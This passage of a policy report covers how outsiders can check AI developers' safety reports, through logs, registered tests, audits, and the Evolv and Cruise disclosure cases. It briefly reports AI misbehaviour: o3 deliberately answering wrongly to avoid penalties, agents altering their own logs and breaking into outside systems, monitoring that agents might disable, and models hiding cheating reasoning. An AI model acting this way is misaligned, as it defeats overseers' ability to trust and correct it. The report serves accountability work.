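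The tests ran on different machines and covered different amounts of text, so the table gives only a sense of scale. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. The 23-day figure is probably too pessimistic, because a developer should need to commit to a fixed set of weights only once. But testing an agent can involve millions of tokens, on models much larger than these. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which builds on *Attestable Audits*, calls zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

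Methods that need less computation offer a weaker guarantee or prove something narrower. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the developer commits to all of the model's internal calculations with a Merkle tree and then reveals a small sample. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the sample took 12.4. But the method depends on an assumption about how distinguishable different models' calculations are, so its guarantee is weaker than a mathematical proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41–59 seconds to produce a proof and under half a second to check it, but the proof concerns the outcome of a model's training, not its score on a safety test.

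Some of the newer designs are meant for regulators. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, a developer first commits to its training data and weights. Auditors can later choose a calculation for the developer to run on them, and the developer must prove that it ran the calculation correctly. In a dispute, the regulator can therefore ask a question that the developer didn't expect when it made the commitment. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes a system for American bank supervisors, who sometimes receive a model's actual weights from banks. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) designs one for the EU AI Act and concludes that full proofs suit occasional audits on demand. For a large model today, an enclave is more practical, provided the recipients trust the hardware's manufacturer.

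### False records, missing records and conversations

A log can show that a developer gave two recipients different versions of a record, but not that the record is true. If OpenAI had logged "no evidence that the model accessed credentials" and given everyone that record, the roots would all have matched and the claim would still have been wrong. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about SCITT, where registration proves only who made a statement. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs go further by proving that a test gave a certain score, but they can't show that the test was good.

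A log also doesn't reveal a record that the developer never put in. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can refuse to register some or all of their statements, and advise recipients not to accept a statement without a receipt. This advice helps with a report that someone has received, but not with an incident that nobody outside the company has heard about. Detecting false and missing records takes other evidence, such as the logs of an organisation that an AI agent broke into.

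The system also doesn't cover spoken statements, so a developer could still tell one recipient something different by phone. Kwon's answer to the Australian committee about the email, OpenAI's briefing of officials on 22 September and Altman's conversation with Marles would not have appeared in a log unless someone had written them up.

A dishonest developer could also try to disown its signature by claiming that someone had stolen its signing key. Witnesses help here too, because their signatures show when they received each root. A claim of theft made only after someone discovers a split view would be hard to believe.

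### No developer is known to keep one

No AI developer is publicly known to keep a log of this kind for its safety reports. One may exist privately between a developer and a few regulators, but other recipients would have no root to compare. Apple does something similar for software by letting outsiders inspect what runs on the servers of its Private Cloud Compute service. Schnabl and colleagues cite this as a model for their published test environment. Apple's system lets users check which program handles their data, but it doesn't cover test results or incidents.

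The cost of computing is unlikely to deter developers from keeping a public log, because a computer can hash and sign a few thousand records in seconds. It is harder to agree on the fields, decide what counts as one incident and find witnesses for the log. Developers also have a reason to avoid a log, since it would preserve every early mistake in a form that a court could use, and no major customer or regulator is known to have asked for one so far. Browsers created the demand for public logs of web certificates. A regulator could do the same for safety reports by requiring a log receipt with every incident report, and a large customer could write the requirement into its contract.

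## Checking that the record is true and complete

Matching hashes show that every recipient has the same record, but the record may still be false or incomplete. Someone has to check it against other evidence of what happened.

### Registering tests and numbering runs

The easiest check starts before the test, when the developer files a short plan with an outside body. The plan gives the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as dangerous. If the developer later changes the scoring rule or drops a test that went badly, anyone with the plan can see the difference. When the plan is sensitive, the developer can file its hash and reveal the text later. Filing the plan should take little extra work, because engineers need most of these details to run the test.

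A register is only useful if someone compares the plans with the results, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Before a clinical trial, researchers register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of autumn 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. One researcher compared each article with the trial's plan, a second checked the comparison, and a senior academic repeated it. A change counted as correct reporting if the trial's authors had declared it.

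Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the standard. Their authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned main outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. The study doesn't show that the authors meant to deceive anyone, and five prestigious journals aren't a random sample. But the comparisons seem reliable, because the team learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it recorded.

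Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them (40%). *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

Each trial took one to seven hours to check. At that rate, checking 40 registered tests of an AI model would take 40 to 280 hours, which is feasible for a regulator. The medical journals had access to the trial plans and had publicly committed to the standard, but nobody could force them to print a correction. An office that registers AI tests would therefore need staff to make the comparisons and the power to demand corrections.

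Registration doesn't reveal how many times a developer ran a test before reporting a result. An independent system can show this by issuing a sequential number before each run starts. If a developer reports runs 31 to 40, a reader can ask what happened in the first 30. Numbering runs takes almost no effort, but gaps in the numbers cause false alarms because engineers often abandon runs that crash or contain a scoring bug. The developer should record the reason for abandoning a run when the run stops.

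A developer could also run a test outside the numbering system. An auditor might notice by comparing the computing used by the numbered runs with the company's total, but this works much better for training runs than for tests, which are usually far smaller.

### Keeping original logs and repeating tests

A log records what a model did during a test or incident. For a test, it should include the instructions and tools the model received, its reasoning, every command and error message, its final answer, and the basis for the score.

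Kirgis and colleagues give examples of what testers can miss if they look only at scores. Some cybersecurity agents found the solutions to their tasks in online blogs. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well. Testers can also learn from logs that a model is more capable than its score suggests. In a test of airline customer service, testers had underestimated by nearly half how often leading agents could succeed five times in a row, because some tasks were faulty or ambiguous.

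*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident investigators have access to logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The paper distinguishes between what a developer should put in its incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask. Reporting to incident databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

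Developers may miss past incidents if they delete their logs too soon. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion up to 54 days after it happened, by searching old training runs. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have known. California requires developers to keep redacted text for five years, but that rule covers only passages removed from published documents, not logs.

Logs may contain customers' data or working attack methods, so developers need to restrict access to them. Agents should also be unable to change their own logs. Some OpenAI agents tried to change theirs before the Hugging Face attack. A model's written reasoning can also become unreliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research that found that strongly penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide such thoughts.

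Repeating a test can show whether a reported result is plausible, even if the auditor doesn't trust the log. Suppose a developer reports that its model breaks into 3% of simulated networks, when the true rate is 31%. An auditor makes 20 new attempts and decides to investigate if at least four succeed. The auditor would catch the false figure 91% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, the auditor would investigate unnecessarily only 0.3% of the time.

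It is expensive to repeat every test, so the auditor chooses a random sample after the developer has reported its results. The chance that the sample includes at least one false result depends on how many there are:

| Tests repeated, out of 40 | One false result | Four false results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread misreporting but can easily miss a single false figure. An auditor with limited time should always repeat the tests that the release decision depends on, plus a random sample of the others. This is possible only if the developer keeps the exact checkpoint and software. Repeating a flawed test reproduces the flaw, and an auditor can't repeat an incident.

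### Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers

An auditor can learn little from tests and logs about why people made a decision. To learn why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June, for example, an auditor would have to ask them what they had seen, who else knew, and whether anyone had objected. Separate interviews are more useful than a group meeting, because the auditor can compare the answers with each other and with messages from the time.

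Interviews take up employees' time but need little computing or specialised equipment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a company's models, technical systems and governance. It rates model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive and the quickest to go out of date. Governance audits, which examine who makes decisions and how staff raise concerns, rate lowest on all three counts.

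Gomez and colleagues describe internal auditors who work for the developer but report to its board. This arrangement can make it easier to give them sensitive information, but they are less independent than outsiders. Even outside auditors may not get honest answers from employees who fear for their jobs, particularly if a manager or company lawyer is in the room.

A whistleblower can reveal something that an auditor might not think to ask about, such as a second set of results or an incident that managers decided not to record. Tests cannot replace these disclosures, which depend on someone taking a personal risk. California's SB 53 reduces that risk for certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Developers may not retaliate against them or use contracts to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous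 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a false report may not be covered. A false sentence about credentials in an email to a foreign agency also might not count as a catastrophic danger. An engineer whom SB 53 doesn't protect would have to rely on California's general law for employees who report suspected illegal acts. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

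### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can combine these checks in a light review or in years of close supervision, and readers of the audit report need to know which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level gives the auditor the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion it supports | What the auditor could still miss | Length and rough cost |
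|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; its chains of thought; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take expert effort to draw out; gaps between policy and practice; deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
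| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, including their weights; training data; continuous monitoring; any decision or relevant employee | Records of computing use confirm that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Several years; several million dollars a year |
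| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; inspections of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | The developer complied with an agreed restriction, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible in January 2026. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that test or audit AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from greater demand for testing and auditing. That is a reason to check the costs and benefits independently, although they openly list what each level can miss.

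The levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a whole company from accurate findings about one part. For example, an auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs internally, or approve a configuration that the developer changes a week later. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so an accurate AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public product would have missed it. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the 27 June decision in incident records or interviews, but only afterwards and only if the sample included it.

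Even an AAL-3 audit depends on the company's monitoring working. OpenAI's October disclosure about its internal agents shows that monitoring can fail, so an auditor who relies on automated monitoring should test whether the company's own agents can switch it off.

### How developers present and control outside audits

Developers rarely give readers enough information to place an outside audit on this scale. Brundage and colleagues described public reporting in January 2026 as "sparse" and inconsistent. System cards often mentioned outside evaluators without describing their methods, and sometimes without naming them. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessments but didn't name the assessors, so readers couldn't ask them for details.

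Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, and those given access before a launch rarely had more than a few weeks. Some developers updated the model during the evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. The statement "independent experts tested the model" could describe any of these evaluations.

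A developer can also shape what an auditor reports without asking for a single false statement:

- **Scope.** The developer decides which models, dates and questions the auditor examines, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood to analyse a single week in July.
- **Access.** The developer withholds the logs or the version without safeguards. The auditor can then truthfully write that it found no evidence of a problem.
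- **Confidentiality.** The auditor finds a problem but may not describe it, or may not mention the material that proves it.
- **Approval.** The developer reviews the report before publication and can delay it or block parts of it.

Even when its contract is fair, an auditor that depends on a developer for future work, or for early access to the next model, has a reason to soften its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing before collapsing in scandal. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, though Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works best.

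A developer's review of an audit report can be useful, because the developer can correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. The engagement terms should let the developer comment on the facts but leave the final text to the auditor, and any deletion should stay visible. Readers should ask to see these terms and check who chose the scope, what access the auditor requested but didn't get, who paid, and who decided the final text.

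### Evolv's two test reports

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons as people walk into stadiums, schools and other venues. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the company's Express scanner and released a report in March 2022. Evolv promoted the scanner's overall score of 2.84 out of 3 as validation by a "fully independent third party".

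BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes a longer, private version of the report, which the research firm IPVM had obtained. The private version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, which it had missed in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. The testers recommended "full transparency to potential customers". An Evolv employee had used tracked changes in a draft from 19 January to delete the knife score and the conclusion that the scanner didn't consistently detect knives.

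The university's centre released the private version by mistake in response to a public records request, according to WCNC Charlotte.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* goes further. Based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, it reports that Evolv paid for the test, helped write the criteria and took the report through at least 14 drafts, which cut its length by more than half. Two sources estimated the payment at about $20,000. IPVM gives a detection rate of 53% for all the knives tested, while the BBC's figures imply 58% for large knives, so the two rates probably cover different sets of knives. IPVM also dates the test to October 2022, which must be a mistake for 2021, since the report came out in March 2022.

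NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv had made no direct edits, that tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback, and that the testers had approved any changes to their comments. It also said its reports are not "a validation of capabilities". If so, Evolv was wrong to describe the report as validation, regardless of who controlled the edits. Evolv didn't dispute the private report's conclusions but argued that publishing them would give attackers a "blueprint". It offers the full report through its *NCS4 Full Report Request* page to qualified security professionals who accept a non-disclosure agreement.

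The security argument justifies withholding some details, and the BBC itself didn't report which knives the scanner had missed. But Evolv could have told the public that the scanner was unreliable on some large knives without naming them. The short version is probably a permitted difference for a security manager who read the full report before buying. But leaving out the knife results looks like a misleading omission for a school that relied on the public score, because those results would affect whether the school also searched bags.

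The Federal Trade Commission's November 2024 case supports much of this account, but only as an allegation. According to Commissioner Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv hadn't disclosed its part in designing the test and removing negative information, or its sponsorship of lunches at NCS4 conferences. His summary of this charge doesn't mention a payment for the test itself, so that detail still depends on IPVM's documents and sources.

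Evolv agreed to a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC said the proposed order would ban unsupported claims about detecting weapons and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The order also covers claims about tests and their results. The order came more than two and a half years after the public report, and in that time venues and schools had been using the report to choose equipment.

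### Four ways to distort information about risks

Evolv's case fits a pattern that Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, trace through the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. They group the practices into four types:

1. **Generating information.** A company influences which research takes place and how. Evolv's alleged role in designing its own test is an example.
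2. **Making information visible.** A company controls who sees the results, inside and outside the firm, as with the private knife score.
3. **Shaping credibility.** A company influences how far people trust the evidence, for example by calling a test independent without disclosing its own part in it.
4. **Acknowledging information.** A company avoids or limits its recognition of a risk. One that never decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold may never have to act on the answer.

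Ezell and Bucknall found these patterns mainly in other industries, so they are things to look for in AI companies, not evidence that a particular company is doing them. The types also call for different checks. Registration limits a developer's control over how it generates results, while original logs and whistleblowers make results harder to hide. Published audit terms help readers judge credibility. The fourth type is the hardest to detect because there may be no record to find, which is presumably why Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include requiring companies to run experiments. They also suggest moving risk assessments outside the company and limiting confidentiality protections.

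### Audit duties and pledges

Illinois's law is the first of the three state laws to require a yearly audit, starting in 2028. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU Code already requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Few qualified organisations are available, so that condition could often excuse signatories from the requirement.

Two California bills from 2025 address in more detail who may act as an auditor. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct, and SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to oversee and certify AI models. Either bill may have been amended or may not have become law, so its status is worth checking in the legislature's records before relying on it.

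The Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but creates no legal duty, so a company that ignored it would risk little beyond its reputation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. By early October, neither company was publicly known to have an embedded evaluator at work. Such evaluators could see decisions as staff make them, which visiting auditors cannot. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the evaluators can examine internal prototypes and publish without the company's approval.

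Some narrower outside reviews have already happened. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Developers could allow this kind of check now for any redacted system card or incident report, and it would cost much less than a full audit.

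## Comparing accounts between authorities and penalising contradictions

An auditor can confirm that one account is true without noticing that the developer told another authority something else. Someone has to compare the accounts, and the developer has to face consequences if they conflict. A robotaxi company has already had its accounts compared and been penalised for contradictions between them.

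On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what it had told whom, and the firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services (Cruise, 2024).

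### What each recipient heard

Cruise knew about the dragging before it briefed any officials. An engineer worked it out from the car's data and told colleagues at 3.45am on 3 October, and managers discussed it in meetings at 6am and 6.45am. The other recipients in the table are the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency.

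| Recipient | First account | When Cruise gave it the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A video that ended around the moment the Cruise car hit her, and a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" | 24 October, in a blog post |
| NHTSA | A video call on 3 October in which the picture cut out; nobody mentioned the dragging | Full video the same afternoon; in writing on 2 November |
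| DMV | A meeting on 3 October; nobody mentioned the dragging, and the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played | Full video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video on 3 October, played several times; Cruise confirmed the dragging when asked | Same meeting |
| CPUC | A phone call on 3 October that didn't mention the dragging; Cruise's employee says he offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst says he didn't | Full video on 19 October, with a written answer that still left out the dragging |

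Cruise gave reporters the worst account. Its communications team drafted the "complete stop" line shortly after midnight, before it knew about the dragging, so the line began as an honest mistake. It became a misleading omission when the team kept using it after the 6.45am meeting. No reader would have guessed from it that the car drove on with a woman underneath, although the line was arguably literally true, because the car did first stop for a fraction of a second.

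NHTSA received two different accounts within an hour. Cruise sent the full video at 1.40pm, then filed a written report at 2.37pm that left out the dragging, although the agency's rules require a description of events after a crash as well as during it. The paralegal who drafted the report hadn't heard about the dragging, but the deputy general counsel, who had to approve it, knew. Notes from a meeting that morning record her view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly".

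A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her health. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates of any kind and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. No lawyer appears to have reviewed that report before the paralegal filed it.

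### How the differences came out

The city officials watched the video over a working internet connection, saw the car move again and asked about it. Two days later, a Forbes reporter told Cruise that the president of the city's Board of Supervisors had described the dragging to him. Cruise chose not to respond, and Forbes published the story on 6 October, four days after the crash. Anyone who compared it with the earlier coverage that day could have seen that the accounts conflicted.

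An NHTSA official raised the omission with Cruise on 13 October, and state officials accused the company of misleading them on 16 October. The DMV later said it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. The law firm JNY Law says on its website that the agency was NHTSA, but the city departments also knew about the movement. Officials discovered the discrepancy because they happened to talk to each other.

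On 24 October, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The CPUC had received the video five days earlier, in response to a formal demand. It therefore ordered Cruise to explain why it shouldn't be penalised both for providing incomplete information and for misleading the public about its dealings with the CPUC.

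### The penalties

| Authority | Outcome | What it punished |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | Immediate suspension of Cruise's driverless permits | The car's behaviour, and Cruise's failure to disclose it |
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Fifteen days without a full account |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million under a consent order, with extra reporting duties | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Attorney in San Francisco, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement | A false report to NHTSA |

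The CPUC's fine of $112,500 was the smallest, although it was the maximum available. Cruise first offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked why it shouldn't pay the daily fine of $7,500 for 15 days instead. *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, from IoT World Today, quotes the judge's finding that Cruise had failed to give "a full account" for those 15 days. SFist (2024) puts Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million, about 70 times the fine.

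Cruise's financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. The suspension did far more damage because it immediately stopped the company's driverless business in California. Cruise soon halted driverless operations in its other cities and cut its workforce by 24% in December 2023. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, citing the cost and the competition. An authority that can withdraw permission to operate therefore has much more power over a company than one that can only fine it. But the DMV suspended Cruise partly because the cars were unsafe, so the case doesn't show what the consequences of misreporting alone would have been.

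### Intent, poor coordination or both

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to one regulator, and discussed it with the city, on the same day it allegedly hid the facts from others.

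This makes a company-wide plan of concealment unlikely, and much of the evidence points to disorganisation. Different people attended different briefings, some saw the full video for the first time alongside the officials, and nobody checked afterwards what each agency had understood. But staff also made deliberate choices. Senior managers decided not to correct the press account, and one employee's message described them as leaning towards silence "unless we're backed into a corner". The team that met NHTSA had prepared an answer about the car's second movement but didn't give it when nobody asked. Two people reported hearing second-hand that, after the DMV meeting, a Cruise participant was relieved that the officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

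One exchange in the report deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel gave it. On 3 October, a Cruise lawyer who had attended the NHTSA call wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Later that month, the lawyer drafted an answer for staff saying that Cruise had shown NHTSA "the full video" on that call. The deputy general counsel approved the answer, but Cruise didn't use it. The two accounts contradict each other unless the lawyer meant that Cruise had tried to show the full video.

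The report is also limited because the people who wrote it worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's. Fortune (2024) described documents showing that Cruise had told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, which goes beyond staying silent while a video played. The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, so its settlement didn't examine whether Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

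When Cruise released the report in January 2024, it also confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, as IoT World Today reported. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with a finding of mere mistakes, although it doesn't show which employee had that intention, and Cruise made it in a deal that could spare it a conviction.

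Cruise's misleading accounts were therefore partly deliberate and partly accidental, and the balance differed by recipient. Cruise deliberately left the press with a false impression. The ten-day report to NHTSA looks like a clerical failure. The briefings fall in between, because the staff meant to show the video but had no good reason to stay silent when playback failed.

### Who may pass a confidential report to whom

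San Francisco's officials could share what they had seen, but an authority that holds a confidential report about an AI model may not be free to share it.

Under SB 53, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" incident reports and reports from protected employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

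The list leaves out foreign authorities, customers and organisations harmed by an incident. It probably leaves out New York's agencies too, since "state agencies" in a Californian statute usually means California's own. The law doesn't expressly forbid sending a report to any of them, but a cautious official will read a list of permitted recipients as complete. The exemption from public-records requests lets the state refuse a request from the public, but doesn't stop one authority from sharing information with another.

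California gives stricter protection to summaries of the risks posed by internal use. The sharing clause doesn't mention them, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. If the report recorded four incidents and a developer had told the European Commission's AI Office about two, readers could not tell whether any of the four involved that developer.

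In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but doesn't prevent them from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is unclear whether a US state's emergency office could join such an arrangement, because the article refers to regulators of "third countries".

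The international network of AI safety institutes fills little of this gap. Ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, founded it in 2024 to work together on the science of testing, and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It can't demand a developer's reports and gives its members no legal right to exchange them. Institutes have mostly got access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, so what an institute may pass on depends on its agreement. Institutes can share information when the developer consents, as when the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

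| Holder and document | Possible recipient | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California, incident report | Federal government; California's agencies, legislature and governor | Allowed, after weighing the risks |
| California, incident report | New York, the AI Office, customers, affected organisations | Not provided for |
| California, internal-use summary | Any other authority | Not provided for, with access restricted |
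| AI Office, Model Report | National authorities in the EU | Allowed, in confidence |
| AI Office, Model Report | Regulators outside the EU | Barred without a confidentiality arrangement |
| Safety institute, test results | Another institute | Depends on the agreement with the developer |

An authority can avoid most of these obstacles by asking the developer for the documents instead of asking the other authority. Before it would consider restoring Cruise's permits, the DMV required the company to hand over all the material it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation. An AI regulator with the power to demand information could likewise ask for every account of an incident that the developer has given to any government. The developer might still lie by leaving one out, but that would be easier to prove than a misleading summary. For records that the developer has logged, the authorities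 could also compare root hashes without sharing any text.

### One common filing

Developers would have less opportunity to give different accounts if every authority accepted the same document. Medicines regulators have come close to this. In 2000, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, agreed on a common technical document for companies applying to sell a new medicine. The first of its five modules contains forms and labels specific to each region. The other four contain summaries, manufacturing data, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials, in the same order everywhere. Regulators in Tokyo and Amsterdam can therefore read the same trial report, though they may still reach different decisions.

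An AI version could put the test results, conditions and incident history in the common part, and each authority's definitions and legal questions in the regional part. The nearest existing proposal is the template by Delaney and colleagues for reports on internal use. They propose that developers report on a regular schedule and also when they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would help authorities receive accounts at the same time. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A developer that reports only every three months could start using such a model and announce it before its next summary was due.

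The main objection to a common filing is that any mistake in it would reach every authority. If Cruise had sent the paralegal's first report to every agency, all the accounts would have agreed and none would have mentioned the dragging. Cruise was found out because its account differed from what city officials had seen. A common filing would also cover only formal documents, whereas Cruise's accounts diverged most in meetings and phone calls. Governments would have to agree on the contents, which took the medicines regulators about a decade after ICH began in 1990, and they might settle on whatever the least demanding of them requires.

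SB 53 already allows a limited form of common filing, since California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. However, such a rule need not require developers to send anything to the state, so California could end up with no account of its own to compare with the federal one.

### A signed statement that the accounts agree

Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company must personally certify its financial reports. An AI law could require an officer to sign a similar statement about safety reports.

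Requiring someone to sign each report would have addressed Cruise's central weakness, because the signatory would have had a reason to ask what other agencies had been told. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no captain of the ship", and the chief executive later complained that he had received inconsistent accounts of what his staff had told regulators. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every accident report together with a regulatory lawyer.

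The officer could certify that they have compared the accounts given to named recipients and know of no difference that would mislead any recipient on a point that matters to them. The officer would list known differences in an attachment. Certifying that the accounts agree would be wrong, because many differences are permitted.

Punishing executives for signing false statements has had mixed results. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged with certifying false accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. An officer can usually say that they relied on subordinates, and a large company can produce many internal sign-offs to support this. Requiring a signature may also delay urgent reports, so an initial notice due within 24 hours should probably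 go out unsigned, with the certificate following a few days later.

### A duty to correct every recipient

The third remedy would require a developer that corrects an account for one recipient to correct it for everyone else who received the same claim. If OpenAI had to tell the Australian public that its agent had retrieved credentials, it would also have to write to the agency it had told that the agent hadn't. SB 53 makes even a correction to the state optional, and its reporting section doesn't require the developer to tell anyone else.

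This duty deals directly with outdated statements, which caused much of the trouble in both cases. It is also a small burden for an honest developer that keeps a register of its claims and who received each one, since the register can serve as a mailing list.

Developers could fairly object that a strict version would produce too many trivial notices. Limiting it to corrections that could change what the recipient does would help. Confidentiality is a harder problem. A correction for a regulator may contain an attack method that customers shouldn't see, so they would need a shorter notice saying which earlier claim no longer holds. Some companies might also delay correcting one recipient's account because they would then have to correct all the others. The deadline should therefore run from when the developer learned of the error, not from its first correction.

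Cruise's failures show where each remedy would have helped:

| Failure | Common filing | Signed statement | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press told that the car stopped | No effect | Only if it covered public claims | Correction due that morning, if the public counts as a recipient |
| DMV not told about the dragging | Little effect on a conversation | The signer might have asked what each agency heard | Correction due that afternoon, after the meeting with the city |
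| NHTSA's written reports left it out | Would have spread the omission | The signer would have had reason to ask the engineers | An update was already due after ten days, and failed |

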